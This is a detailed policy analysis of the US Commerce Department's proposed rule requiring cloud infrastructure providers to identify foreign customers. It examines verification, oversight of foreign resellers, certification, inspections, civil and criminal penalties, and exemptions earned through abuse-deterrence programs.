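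#### IP addresses

The IP address requirement makes sense only as a continuing duty to keep logs, because nobody has accessed an account before it is opened. The proposed text suggests this reading by linking the logs to "ongoing verification" that the foreign person owns or controls the account.

SIIA (2024) argued that logging foreign customers' IP addresses would be illegal because providers would have to use a "pen register" or "trap and trace device." These tools record where communications go or come from, but not their content. Federal law generally prohibits anyone from installing them without a court order.

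The argument probably goes too far. The same law, at 18 U.S.C. 3121(b), lets communications providers record this information with the user's consent, or to protect users from abuse of the service. SIIA did not discuss these exceptions. A provider might meet the consent exception by adding a clause to its customer agreement. Foreign privacy law could be harder to overcome because some countries treat IP addresses and employees' access logs as personal data, as Voci noted for the US Chamber of Commerce.

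The Department adopted the IP logging requirement from the list in the 2021 cyber order, but dropped that list's national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome. For the same reason, it could have considered a lighter logging requirement, such as recording only a customer's first access and any later change of country.

### Verifying identity to a "reasonable belief"

After collecting a foreign customer's details, the provider must verify them well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It can use documents, other methods or both. If it uses documents, its program must specify which ones it accepts and how it checks that they are valid. The program must also describe any other methods the provider uses, such as comparing the details with a commercial database.

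If the usual methods fail to verify a company's identity or leave the provider in doubt, the provider would seek more information about the people behind the company, including those who sign for the account.

The Department said this flexibility would minimize the burden on providers. It asked whether it should require specific checks for everyone, such as confirming an email address or a payment method, and whether the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would help providers. It was also open to digital forms of identification and to technology that verifies people while revealing less about them.

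The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that flexibility without standards would leave providers unsure how to comply. The proposed rule defines "risk-based" by listing what a provider should consider: its services, the ways customers open accounts, the information available and the customer base. It doesn't specify how much checking each level of risk requires. The Coalition argued that even for a service with minimal computing power and almost no risk of abuse, a provider could not tell what information would be enough to conclude that an individual was a U.S. person, or whether it could rely on the customer's own answer. Providers would tend to demand documents from everybody because they would face civil penalties, which the Coalition put at up to $250,000 per violation.

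This is a fair criticism, and the problem would affect smaller companies without compliance lawyers most. Under section 7.305, the Department would notify a provider of specific shortcomings in its program and give it a reasonable time to fix them, so the Coalition was less persuasive when it claimed that providers would learn of their mistakes too late to correct them. But the text doesn't guarantee that a provider that fixes the shortcomings will avoid a penalty.

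To reduce the uncertainty, the Coalition asked for safe harbors, meaning practices that the Department would accept in advance as compliance. A provider would qualify if its policies or contracts let it suspend customers it had reason to suspect of illegal use. It would then need no identification program for services sold mainly to individuals and small or medium-sized businesses. For other services, it could accept a foreign individual's own statement of identity unless it had specific reasons to think the statement false.

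Those safe harbors would remove much of the rule. The 2021 cyber order was a response to attackers who move quickly from one rented server to the next, which is easy to do with cheap servers sold to the general public. The Department could have given providers more certainty by publishing worked examples of what it considered adequate for different products, such as a small virtual server and a large computing cluster.

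Voci proposed applying the rule only to customers from "countries of concern" or, failing that, exempting customers from close allies and trading partners, including members of NATO and the free trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. Either change would spare many honest customers a document check. But providers would still have to classify every customer, by country as well as by U.S. person status, and an attacker could avoid the check by pretending to be Canadian instead of American.

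### Using an account before verification is complete

Section 7.302(d)(2) requires procedures for verifying foreign customers "prior to opening the Account". Yet under paragraph (d)(3), the program must describe how a customer may use an account while the provider is still trying to verify the customer's identity. The provider might restrict what the customer can do or monitor the account more closely. If foreign customers can't open accounts before verification, it is unclear which new customers these terms would apply to.

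Both provisions could apply to existing accounts. A customer may already have an account when the rule takes effect, a new beneficial owner may join later, or a repeat check may raise doubts. This reading gives both provisions a purpose, but it doesn't fit easily with the rest of the text. The program must also specify when a provider "should not open an Account" for someone it can't identify, which implies that the provider could sometimes open one.

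The mismatch may come from the Treasury's identification rule for banks, 31 CFR 1020.220, which contains a similar provision about customers whose verification is pending. The provision makes sense for banks because they can verify a customer within a reasonable time after opening the account. The Department seems to have borrowed it but set a stricter deadline for verification.

The Department asked in the preamble of the proposed rule whether providers should be able to grant access before verification succeeds. BSA wanted providers to have that option, arguing that customers would otherwise move to foreign providers that don't make them wait.

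A provider could lose business if checks delayed new customers by several days, but an attacker may need a server only briefly. Voci cited a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to move beyond the first system they had compromised. The fastest took two minutes. Allowing unrestricted access during a check that lasts days would therefore defeat much of the purpose of verifying customers. Limited access seems a sensible compromise, especially if the provider restricts the traffic that a new server can send to other networks.

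The provider's program must specify when it will close an account whose customer it ultimately can't verify, or take other measures, such as additional monitoring. A customer who never proves an identity might therefore keep the server while being monitored. However, the certification form in section 7.304 suggests that the account must be closed, because it would require the date on which the provider will shut down an account that remains unverified.

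The program must also include ways to manage accounts or provide redress when verification goes wrong. In the preamble, the Department mentions legitimate customers who fail the check and people whose stolen details were used to open an account.

### Keeping records and checking again

A provider would have to keep identifying information about foreign customers and beneficial owners. It would also have to record how it verified their identities, the results, and how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. It could keep a description of a document such as a passport instead of a copy, which would reduce the harm if someone stole the records.

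Providers would have to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closes the account or last accesses it. The proposed rule doesn't specify which date counts if they differ. If a customer left an account open but unused, the provider might be able to delete the records after two years even though the customer could still log in. The Department raised part of this problem when it asked whether providers should request the details again when a foreign customer returns to an account after more than two years.

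The Department proposed the two-year retention period because law enforcement might need the records if it came to suspect an account. BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days. It argued that stored personal data attracts thieves, and that keeping so much would conflict with data minimization, the principle that organizations should hold only the data they need. It cited guidance from the Department's own standards agency.

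Neither side offered figures on how long investigators usually take to ask for such records. The SolarWinds intrusion suggests 90 days could be too short. The attackers began distributing their malicious software update around March 2020, but the public learned of it only in December. A provider following BSA's limit could by then have deleted the records of a server the attackers stopped using that spring.

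The provider would also have to protect the records, using encryption or other methods, and deny access to employees who don't need them. The Department described the 2021 cyber order as allowing third parties access only if this is both consistent with the order and allowed by law. The proposed text permits access that is consistent with the rule "or lawful". Read literally, the "or" would allow any sharing that another law doesn't forbid. This may be a drafting error, but customers would have reason to want it corrected.

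Another safeguard, notifying customers about the disclosure of their identifying information, appears only in the definitions. Section 7.301 defines a CIP as a program that covers, among other things, how the provider will give this notice. Section 7.302 does not require the notice, so a provider would not know when to send one or what to put in it.

Finally, customers would have to tell the provider when they add beneficial owners, and the provider would have to check periodically that their information was still accurate. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought full compliance would probably be "practically impossible", because the provider might have to keep verifying every owner's physical and IP addresses. The proposed rule is less demanding than that, because it requires "risk-based" procedures and sets no interval for the checks. A provider could reasonably check a small, low-risk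 customer less often than a company renting thousands of servers, but it would have to decide how often to check without guidance from the Department.

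## Holding foreign resellers to the same checks

A US provider that has checked every foreign customer may still not know who uses its servers, because some customers resell the computing they rent. A hosting company in Singapore, for example, might rent a hundred virtual servers and sublet them to people the provider has never heard of. Section 7.303 of the proposed rule would make the provider responsible for ensuring that foreign resellers identify their own customers. The explicit duty comes from the 2023 AI order, which Trump later revoked, but the 2021 cyber order had already stated that foreign resellers help attackers evade detection.

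### What a provider would need from its resellers

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the duties on the US provider, not on the foreign reseller. The provider would have to:

- ensure that each foreign reseller keeps and follows a written CIP
- give the Department a copy of that CIP within ten calendar days of a request
- act on evidence that a reseller has no CIP, isn't following it, or isn't trying in good faith to prevent malicious use
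- end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knows the reseller hasn't fixed the problems, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of malicious use

Section 7.305 would require providers to already have copies of the document, so they wouldn't have to get it from a company abroad in only ten days. In the preamble, the Department expected to give providers up to a year to explain the requirements to their resellers and collect information from them. It couldn't estimate the number of foreign resellers because only the providers have that information.

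Foreign resellers would have to run largely the same checks as the providers. "Foreign" would still mean foreign to the United States, so a German reseller would have to collect the full list of details from its German customers but not its American ones.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that resellers would have to give their customer data to their suppliers, which could then compete for the same customers. The regulatory text doesn't clearly require this, and a customer identification program (CIP) is a set of procedures, not a customer list. But if the data stays with the reseller, a court order served on the US provider might still produce only the reseller's name. Investigators could expect the reseller to have useful records, but would need its cooperation, or its government's, to get them.

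One sentence on record-keeping gives some support to the Coalition's fear. Section 7.302(e) covers records about people who buy from foreign resellers, but it requires only "U.S. IaaS providers" to keep the records for two years. Read literally, the sentence would require them to store identity records for people they have never dealt with. The Department probably meant resellers to keep their own records, since section 7.303(b) applies all of paragraph (e) to their programs.

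### Whether resellers must check again

Section 7.302(f) would require US providers' programs to include procedures for periodically reviewing customers' details. The proposed rule is inconsistent about whether this requirement applies to foreign resellers, because four provisions list different paragraphs of section 7.302.

| Provision | What it does | Paragraphs of 7.302 listed | Includes periodic review? |
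|---|---|---|---|
| 7.302(c) | Describes the CIP that a reseller needs | (c), (d) and (e) | No |
| 7.303(b) | Tells the provider to require a CIP | (d) through (f) | Yes |
| 7.303(e) | Tells the provider to ensure compliance and act on failures | (c) through (e) | No |
| 7.305(a) | Sets the standard for the Department's inspections | (b) through (f) | Yes |

A reseller that verifies a company at sign-up but never checks it again, even after a new owner takes over, would satisfy two of these provisions but not the other two.

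The proposed rule is probably best read as requiring resellers to carry out periodic review. The Department wrote in the preamble that resellers' programs must meet the requirements for US providers' programs. Providers would also have to describe on the certification form how they continue to verify their customers, and submit the same information for their resellers. But section 7.303(e), which covers ending reseller relationships, omits periodic review, so a provider couldn't be sure whether it had to end its contract with a reseller that failed to recheck customers.

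### When a provider must drop a reseller

The preamble describes a stricter termination duty than the regulatory text. In the preamble, a provider that receives evidence of a reseller's failure, or of malicious activity, must end the relationship within 30 days. SIIA summarized the proposal similarly. Under the regulatory text, the 30-day duty applies if the provider knows that the reseller hasn't remedied the problem, which implies that the reseller gets a chance to fix it first.

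The text leaves the order of events unclear. The provider must "take steps to close the foreign reseller account" as soon as it receives the evidence, apparently before it knows whether the reseller will fix anything. The text also doesn't specify when the 30 days begin. The reseller has less than a month to fix its program if they run from the first evidence, but could have much longer if they run from the day the provider learns that the reseller has failed to act.

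The other ground for termination, increased risk, has no threshold. Almost any reseller adds some risk, because it brings in customers whom the provider hasn't met. BSA said it was unclear how a provider would assess the increase in risk. It also objected that providers can't see into a reseller's systems, so they can't judge whether the reseller is making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse. It asked the Department to remove the duty to close accounts on that ground.

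The duty to close an account arises only when a provider receives evidence, so the objection is weaker than it would be if providers had to actively monitor their resellers. A provider that gets repeated, credible reports of attacks from one reseller's servers, and no answer when it asks about them, has evidence for judging that reseller's good faith. Removing the good-faith ground would protect a reseller that kept a respectable written program but ignored every complaint. The Department could instead have listed examples of bad faith, such as failing to answer abuse reports.

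Providers had more reason to worry about their own liability. Section 7.309 would prohibit a provider from "continuing to transact" with a foreign reseller that has no customer identification program or doesn't follow it. The prohibition doesn't refer to the provider's knowledge, unlike the 30-day duty to terminate a reseller that hasn't fixed its problems. A provider could therefore violate the prohibition, as worded, by doing business with a reseller that had sent it a convincing but fictitious program.

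The law firm DWT (2024) wrote that enforcement "rests squarely with the U.S. IaaS provider" and that the government would have no direct way to act against foreign resellers. This is mostly right, although Section 7.309 prohibits false statements made to the Department "indirectly through any other person", which might cover a reseller that lied to its provider for a certification. Even then, the Department would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

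Providers would probably have tried to protect themselves by contract, for example with a right to audit the reseller. Commenting on the separate duty to report AI training, SIIA predicted that providers would have to renegotiate existing contracts with customers and resellers. The identification rules would probably have required renegotiation too, since few older contracts are likely to require a reseller to run an identification program. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected some providers to restructure their distribution arrangements, even where this was inefficient or created conflicts of interest.

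Termination would also affect the reseller's customers. A clinic that had passed every identity check could lose its server because the reseller had failed to check someone else. Section 7.303 does not provide for moving such customers to another seller. For resellers that fail to report AI training, the Department instead proposed a warning, then a suspension that the provider could lift.

### Who counts as a foreign reseller

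The regulatory text defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person who has opened an IaaS account to supply IaaS products, "in whole or in part", to someone else. The definition comes from the 2023 AI order. The product supplied must itself be IaaS, so the reseller's customers must be able to run software they choose.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the Department gave no guidance on when combining rented computing with other functions makes it a different service rather than a resale. The coalition proposed limiting reseller accounts to products that a company buys for resale with the provider's express authorization and that have no capabilities beyond those of the original product.

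Both limits would create loopholes. A reseller could add a minor feature, such as its own backup tool, and argue that it was no longer selling the original product. The authorization requirement would exclude companies that resell without telling the provider, which may be the ones investigators most want to find. A fairer limit would excuse a provider that had no reason to know about the resale. The proposed rule doesn't clearly do this, although section 7.303(a) applies only to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" resale.

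#### A foreign software company

A Portuguese company that runs its accounting program on rented US servers isn't a reseller if its customers can use only that program. The US provider would check the company's identity, as it would for any foreign customer, but not its users' identities. The words "in part" don't make the company a reseller, because they cover a company that rents a hundred servers and sublets ten, not every company whose product uses some rented storage.

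The answer is less certain if the company lets customers write and run their own code, as many data analysis services do, because its platform might then count as IaaS. The platform exclusion BSA requested would probably exempt such a company from the reseller rules too, provided customers came mainly for its built-in tools.

#### A managed-service firm

Many businesses pay an outside firm to run their servers. If the client has its own account with the US provider and the firm only administers it, the client is the customer and the firm isn't a reseller. If the firm holds the account and gives each client a server to control, the firm is a reseller, even if it also handles updates and maintenance, because the definition of IaaS includes managed products.

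In a third arrangement, the firm holds the account and installs whatever programs the client requests, without giving the client direct access. The Department didn't explain whether a client who can choose software but not install it is "able to deploy and run" it.

#### A US provider's own subsidiary

A foreign subsidiary that sells its American parent's computing is a reseller only if it has an account with the parent. The proposed rule defines an account as a "formal business relationship" for providing IaaS in which the details of transactions are recorded. A written agreement between the two companies, with charges entered in their books, seems to meet that definition.

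Whether a provider's foreign subsidiaries count as resellers matters because large American cloud companies commonly sign up European customers through subsidiaries in countries such as Ireland and Luxembourg. If those subsidiaries aren't resellers, perhaps nobody would have to identify their customers under the rule. If they are, the parent could easily make them run identification programs, because it controls them. But the threat of termination makes little sense between a parent and its subsidiary.

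#### A reseller of a reseller

Suppose the hosting company in Singapore sublets twenty of its servers to a company in Vietnam, which rents them to its own customers. The Singaporean company must identify the Vietnamese one. It is unclear whether anyone must identify the final users, because the preamble and the regulatory text differ.

One passage of the preamble describes a foreign reseller as having an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider". The Vietnamese company doesn't have one, so under that description the checks would stop with the company in Singapore. But the definition in the proposed rule itself requires only an IaaS account, which the Vietnamese company has with the Singaporean one. Under that definition, the US provider would be responsible for the program of a company it has no contract with. It would have to work through the Singaporean company, perhaps by requiring it to impose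 the same terms on anyone who resells the servers.

The version in the text fits the rule's purpose better, because an attacker could otherwise avoid identification by renting from the second reseller instead of the first. It also strengthens the complaint about liability for other companies' conduct.

### Conflicts with foreign law

A foreign reseller must obey its own country's laws, which may limit the personal data it can collect. CCIA cited the data minimization principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). SIIA added that the US rule might require more than foreign data protection laws allow, and that providers cannot compel foreigners to supply the information.

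In the preamble, the Department answered that it had tried to make the rule consistent with international obligations, either because the information wasn't protected or because exemptions applied, but it didn't identify the exemptions. The GDPR lets companies process personal data to comply with a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU law or a member state's law. A European reseller would need another ground, such as its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, and would have to show that customers' rights did not outweigh that interest. It might succeed, at least for basic details such as names and payment information.

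Section 7.303 has no exception for conflicts with national law. If a foreign reseller's national law forbade a required check, the provider would have to end the relationship unless the Secretary exempted that reseller.

CCIA also objected that resellers would have to collect data even when their customers use servers outside the United States. The rule would require this because it counts a product as American if a U.S. person owns it, wherever it operates. For example, it would cover a French company that resells an American company's servers in Paris to French customers. CCIA warned that foreign governments could demand the new records, or copy the rule to target dissidents and journalists. The rule would leave some resellers holding much more customer data, although governments can already demand whatever records local companies have.

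The political risk was greatest in Europe. Voci noted that European officials regularly criticize the CLOUD Act, a US law that can require American cloud companies to produce data they store abroad. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and ten other associations, including Japanese and German industry bodies, warned that customers might think providers were collecting personal information to share it with law enforcement. Leaving the records with independent foreign resellers would ease that worry somewhat, but would also make them harder for American investigators to obtain.

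### Resellers in the United States

An American reseller counts as a provider, so it would have to certify its own customer identification program and answer directly to the Department. Its supplier would not have to collect that program or end the relationship if the reseller failed to follow it, because Section 7.303 applies only to foreign resellers. An American reseller that supplied foreign resellers would have to supervise them, as any other provider would.

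A US reseller that adopted its supplier's CIP would still have to carry out the checks. This option would be open only to a company that is "only a reseller", so one that also rents out its own servers would apparently have to write its own program. The Department asked whether small resellers would find this difficult, and whether resellers already ask their customers for identification.

It is less clear whether a foreign reseller could adopt its supplier's program. The preamble offers this option to US resellers, while the proposed regulatory text offers it to "any IaaS provider" that only resells. Section 7.303(b) lists the paragraphs that apply to foreign resellers, and the one containing the option is not among them. A foreign reseller could still copy a suitable program, and the Department expected providers to advise their resellers on how to comply.

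The proposed rule would classify a reseller as American or foreign by where it is organized or located, regardless of who owns it. The hosting company in Singapore could therefore form a Delaware company to hold its account and resell the servers. The US provider would have to check any foreign beneficial owners of the new company, but it would no longer have to supervise how that company identified its customers. The Department would have to do that instead, and would first need to learn that the company existed.

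## Certifying the program, being inspected and facing penalties

Section 7.304 would require each IaaS provider to file a certification form when it puts its CIP into effect, and to renew it every year unless it had earned an exemption. These forms would be the Department's main source of information about which companies sell IaaS and how they check their customers. To find a company that never filed, the Department would need public information, an investigator's lead or a tip. Section 7.310 provides an address for tips.

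### The certification form

The provider would describe its CIP on the form and attest that the written program meets the standards in section 7.302. It would not have to attach the program itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted facts about the provider's business. The form would cover:

- the tools the provider uses to verify foreign customers
- its procedures for learning of changes in a customer's ownership and for rechecking customers' information
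- its tools for detecting malicious cyber activity, how it uses them, and how it reports what it finds to the authorities
- its procedures and tools for detecting when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could serve malicious cyber activity
- how it makes foreign resellers keep CIPs, and a list of those resellers
- the number of its IaaS customers and employees, and a description of its services and customer bases abroad
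- the number and locations of its "foreign beneficial owners"
- the name and contact details of the person who manages the CIP
- the number of accounts held by foreign customers it has not verified

The item on beneficial owners is confusing because it refers to the provider's own owners, while section 7.301 defines a beneficial owner as someone who owns or controls a customer. The Department may have wanted to know about foreign influence over cloud companies, or about the people who own or control their customers.

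The last item on the list requires the most detail. For each unverified foreign customer, the provider would give the date it opened the account, a timeline of the steps to verify the customer, and anything else it knows about the nature of the account. It would also state when it will remove the account if verification keeps failing, and how it will stop the customer from opening another.

A provider might hesitate to list its unverified accounts honestly, because Section 7.302 generally requires verification before an account opens and each account listed could be a violation. The list would also miss the customers who matter most, attackers who pass as Americans or whose forged passports the provider accepts.

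BSA asked the Department to drop the customer numbers and the description of foreign customer bases. It argued that specific attackers, not customer bases, carry out malicious activity. It also warned that collecting such broad information would damage trust in American companies and weaken the US government's position when it objects to similar demands by other governments.

The argument about trust is the better of the two. The totals would help the Department decide which providers to inspect, though they would not identify an attacker. For example, 500 unverified accounts would be far more alarming at a provider with 600 customers than at one with five million. A range would serve this purpose almost as well as an exact number and would reveal less about the business. Section 7.304 also contains no confidentiality rule for the forms, so providers would have to rely on general law, such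 as the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

Providers would have to collect the same information from their foreign resellers and submit it every year, so a reseller would have to tell its supplier how many customers and employees it has. The reseller would apparently also list its own foreign resellers on the form, which could let the Department see a second layer of resale.

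### When providers would have to file

In the preamble, the Department anticipated a one-year compliance period, but it said only that it would "consider" an adjustment period for some provisions. The regulatory text contains no such period. If the Department had finalized that text unchanged, without adding a compliance date, the duties could have begun when the rule took effect, perhaps 60 days after publication.

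Even a year might be too short for some companies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work to set up a CIP. Voci asked for at least two years from the Department's decision on a provider's exemption request. A small company starting from nothing would probably have to begin work before the final rule came out, without knowing exactly what the rule would require.

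A "newly established" provider would have to file its certification form before giving any foreign customer an account. Until then, it could serve Americans, provided it could tell which customers were American. Any provider would also have to file a form for a new foreign reseller before supplying that reseller.

Filing would be enough, because the regulatory text does not require the Department to approve a CIP before the provider starts business. The preamble is less clear. The Department asked there whether it should receive and approve all CIPs, and it also described failing to "seek reauthorization" each year as a violation, although the regulatory text creates no authorization to renew.

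The window for annual renewal would open 60 days before the anniversary of the last filing. A provider that filed on 1 June would renew between 2 April and 1 June of the following year. It would update its earlier answers and attest that it had:

- reviewed its CIP and kept it in line with the rule
- revised it for changes in its services and in the threats it faces
- counted the times it could not verify a customer, and recorded how each case ended

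According to the preamble, a provider would have to report how often verification failed, but the proposed rule's text would only require it to attest that it had kept count. With only that attestation, the Department might never learn how often the checks stopped anyone, because people whom a provider turns away never get an account and so would not appear among the unverified accounts on the form.

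Between renewals, a provider would have to notify the Department of a significant change in its operations or corporate structure, a material change to a CIP, or a new contact person for its own CIP or a reseller's. The preamble is stricter and would have providers report "any updates" to a CIP. Neither version sets a deadline for the notice.

BSA wanted to keep the notices of significant change but drop the annual certification. It predicted that the vast majority of renewals would contain little new information and that the Department would have to hire many people to read them. The Department had estimated that monitoring compliance would take two full-time employees. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered that far too few for the range of companies the rule might cover. Two people could perhaps manage a few dozen large providers, but they could not do much with thousands of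 forms, especially if each provider added one for every foreign reseller.

Under BSA's plan, the Department could not distinguish a provider with nothing to report from one that had stopped paying attention. A one-page annual statement that nothing material had changed would avoid most of the paperwork and make someone at the company responsible for checking that it was true.

### How the Department would inspect a program

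Under section 7.305, a provider would have ten calendar days after a Department request to submit its own CIP or a foreign reseller's. If the Department found shortcomings, the provider would have to fix them by the Department's deadline, then resubmit the program.

The Department could also carry out broader compliance assessments, annually or whenever it thought the risk justified one. It would consider whether foreign attackers were using a company's services or were likely to, and whether the company had failed to file a certification or to adopt measures the Department had recommended. It would also consider whether a foreign person was using the service to train a covered AI model, or was likely to. The rule would not prohibit such training, so a provider could be inspected because of lawful business that it had properly reported.

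The assessments would rely on "available information", such as the certification forms, public reports and other information the Department obtained. Section 7.305 does not provide for entering a provider's offices or examining its servers. The Department could make follow-up assessments to see whether a provider had fixed its problems, and it could request an audit.

An audit might be the most useful of these tools, because a provider can have an excellent written program that its staff ignore. But the text does not specify who would conduct the audit, who would pay for it or whether the provider could refuse it. In the preamble, the Department asked whether it should require internal or third-party audits.

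After an assessment, the Department could recommend improvements. These could include special measures that the provider "must take", so not every recommendation would be optional. Ignoring any other recommendation would count as a risk factor and could lead to another assessment. It might also be a violation, because section 7.309 prohibits failing to comply with the Department's "notices or orders", and the Department did not explain whether a recommendation is a notice.

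The Department could also refer a provider's transactions for review under subpart B of the same part of the code. That subpart carries out the 2019 order on technology supply chains. It lets the Department block, or attach conditions to, certain transactions involving technology designed, made or supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction. A referral would therefore suit a case in which a Chinese company resold American computing, but it would be much harder to use against an American provider that ran its own servers on American equipment and had only failed to check its customers properly.

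#### The Department's "sole discretion"

Section 7.305 gives the Department "sole discretion" over the time and manner of assessments and over the evaluation of risk. Industry groups' complaints about the Department's discretion mainly concerned exemptions. CCIA, for example, objected that a provider could lose an exemption without notice or a chance to appeal.

Similar complaints would apply to only part of the inspection process. Agencies normally choose whom to inspect, and a company that could contest the choice could delay an inspection for months. The lack of an appeal against the result is harder to defend. The Department alone would decide whether a program met the "risk-based" standard, which the industry already found vague, and how long the provider had to change it. Giving the provider a right to answer the findings in writing before they became final would add little to the Department's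 work.

### What the rule would prohibit

Section 7.309 lists eight prohibitions. A provider would violate the rule by failing to implement or maintain a CIP, failing to file a report or certification, or continuing to do business with a foreign reseller that has no adequate CIP. It would also violate the rule by disobeying the Department's directions or failing to suspend a reseller that does not report AI training. The remaining prohibitions cover false or misleading statements to the Department, conspiracies and attempts to break the rule, and helping someone else break it.

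The prohibition on false statements could also cover statements that become misleading later, because a statement to the Department would remain in effect until the provider corrected it. If a provider certifies in January that an outside company checks its customers' passports, then cancels that contract in March, the certification could be misleading by April even though it was true when made.

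Most of the prohibitions apply regardless of what the provider knew or intended, so an honest mistake could lead to a fine. The Department wrote in the preamble that unintentional violations would be more likely to bring civil penalties than criminal ones.

### Civil penalties

Under IEEPA, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction behind the violation, whichever is greater.

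The adjusted figure is now $377,700, according to eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, part of the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. It was $368,136 when the Department published the proposal. The new maximum applies to penalties the Department assesses after 15 January 2025, even for earlier violations, under eCFR's *Effective date of adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The figure would normally have risen again in 2026, but Vought (2026), the White House budget director, told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts. A government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data legally required for the calculation.

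Suppose a provider opens an account for a foreign company without verifying its identity, and the company pays $300,000 for computing. If the Department treats that payment as the value of the transaction, the maximum penalty is twice that value, or $600,000, because this exceeds the fixed amount of $377,700. For any transaction worth less than $188,850, the maximum is $377,700.

The total also depends on how the Department counts violations, which the proposed rule does not explain. If the provider failed to verify forty customers who paid $1,000 each, the Department might treat this as one failure to implement a CIP, with a maximum penalty of $377,700. If it counted each account separately, the maximum would be $15,108,000, though the accounts brought in only $40,000. Smaller companies selling cheap servers would therefore have the most reason to worry about how violations are counted.

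These are maximums, and the Department could impose much less. But the proposed rule has no scale for setting the amount and no stated reduction for a provider that reports its own mistake. Section 7.310 distinguishes its tip address from the "voluntary self-disclosure" process in the export control rules, under which companies can earn more lenient treatment.

Before imposing a civil penalty, the Department would have to send a written notice explaining the violation and the proposed amount. The recipient could petition against it within 30 calendar days, and the Secretary would decide within 30 days of receiving the petition. If the recipient did not pay, the government could sue in federal district court.

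### Criminal penalties

A person who willfully violates the rule could be fined up to $1 million, and an individual could also go to prison for up to 20 years. The same maximums would apply to willfully attempting or conspiring to violate the rule, and to aiding a violation. Making false statements to the government is a separate federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

In the preamble, the Department wrote that "intentionally or knowingly" violating the rule could bring criminal penalties, but the regulatory text requires willfulness, as does IEEPA. Courts usually interpret "willfully" in criminal law to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An engineer who knowingly opened an account without a passport check, but had never heard of the rule, might meet the preamble's standard but probably would not meet the willfulness standard.

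BSA asked the Department to remove the criminal penalties. It called them disproportionate, said the civil penalties were more than sufficient, and warned that the threat of prosecution would make foreign providers more attractive. The argument against prosecution is reasonable when a company has tried to comply with vague requirements, but weak when an executive certifies a program that does not exist.

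Removing the paragraph would probably have changed little, because IEEPA itself makes it a crime to willfully violate a regulation issued under it, and the Department cannot repeal a statute. The Department could have reassured providers more effectively by publishing when it would refer a case to prosecutors.

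## Earning an exemption with an abuse deterrence program

Under section 7.306, a provider could ask the Secretary of Commerce to exempt it from identifying its customers if it first set up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP) to detect malicious activity on its accounts and act on it. Unlike a CIP, which checks who a provider's foreign customers are, an ADP mainly monitors what customers' accounts do, wherever the customers live.

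The idea comes from Trump's 2021 cyber order, which let the Secretary exempt providers that follow "security best practices" against abuse. The order didn't define those practices, and the Department hadn't settled on them by 2024. In the proposed rule's preamble, the Department asked commenters whether suitable practices existed and suggested better event logs as one possibility.

### What the program would have to contain

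An abuse deterrence program (ADP) would be voluntary, but a provider that wanted the exemption would need "reasonable policies and procedures," scaled to its size and products, for a series of tasks. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have adapted the list from the Federal Trade Commission's identity theft rule, 16 CFR 681.1, which requires lenders and some other businesses to watch customer accounts for signs of fraud. The tasks appear in the same order, often in the same words.

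The provider would begin by choosing its red flags. A red flag is a pattern, practice or specific activity that indicates possible malicious cyber-enabled activity. To choose them, the provider would consider the types of accounts it offers, how customers open and use them, how it monitors them, and the attacks it has already suffered. It would also draw on known vulnerabilities, attackers' methods and outside alerts. The proposed rule's three example categories are suspicious identity information, unusual account activity, and warnings from customers, identity theft victims, the police or others.

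Suppose a company rents out small servers for $5 a month. One red flag it might choose is a new server trying to log in to thousands of other people's machines within its first hour. The company would then need a way to detect this, such as software that counts the connections leaving each server without reading the customer's files. The proposed rule doesn't prescribe a particular tool, though it calls for privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics "as feasible".

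When the software raises the flag, the company would have to respond appropriately. It could monitor the account, contact the customer, change passwords, accept only trusted payment methods, refuse a new account, suspend or close an existing one, or notify law enforcement. It could also decide to do nothing, for example if the customer is a security tester with permission to probe those machines. The proposed rule also lists reopening the account under a new number, which makes sense for a stolen credit card but does little to stop an attacker who rented the server.

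The company would have to update its ADP regularly as attackers' methods and its own business change. Its board, a board committee or a designated senior manager would have to approve the first written version and stay involved afterwards. The company would also have to train staff as necessary and oversee how its resellers handle red flags.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected an abuse deterrence program to be more burdensome than a CIP. It also objected that a provider can't look for suspicious identity information without collecting identity information, which would negate the benefit of the exemption. The second objection goes too far, because suspicious identity information is only an example of a red flag, and a provider could also flag a payment card that its owner has reported stolen, without checking a passport.

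### How the Secretary would decide

The provider would apply electronically, describing its ADP in writing. The Secretary could ask for more information and would have to consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, as well as the Director of National Intelligence. The decision would depend on five factors:

- whether the ADP's size and complexity suit the provider's products
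- whether the ADP is robust enough at deterring, detecting and responding to red flags
- whether the provider oversees its resellers effectively
- how far the provider cooperates with law enforcement by supplying forensic information
- whether the provider takes part in a data-sharing consortium

The Department did not weight these factors or set a minimum score. The Secretary "may" grant an exemption, so even a provider that did well on all five would have no right to one. The proposed rule sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't excuse applicants from the CIP while they wait. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for a timeframe and for examples of acceptable red flags, reseller arrangements and collaborative efforts.

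#### Whether cooperation would stay voluntary

The proposed rule describes cooperation with law enforcement as "voluntary" and limits it to what other laws allow. This is accurate in the narrow sense that refusing a request would not violate the rule, and a provider that refused might still earn its exemption on the other factors. But the provider could not know how much the refusal would count against it. The pressure to cooperate would continue after approval, because the Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

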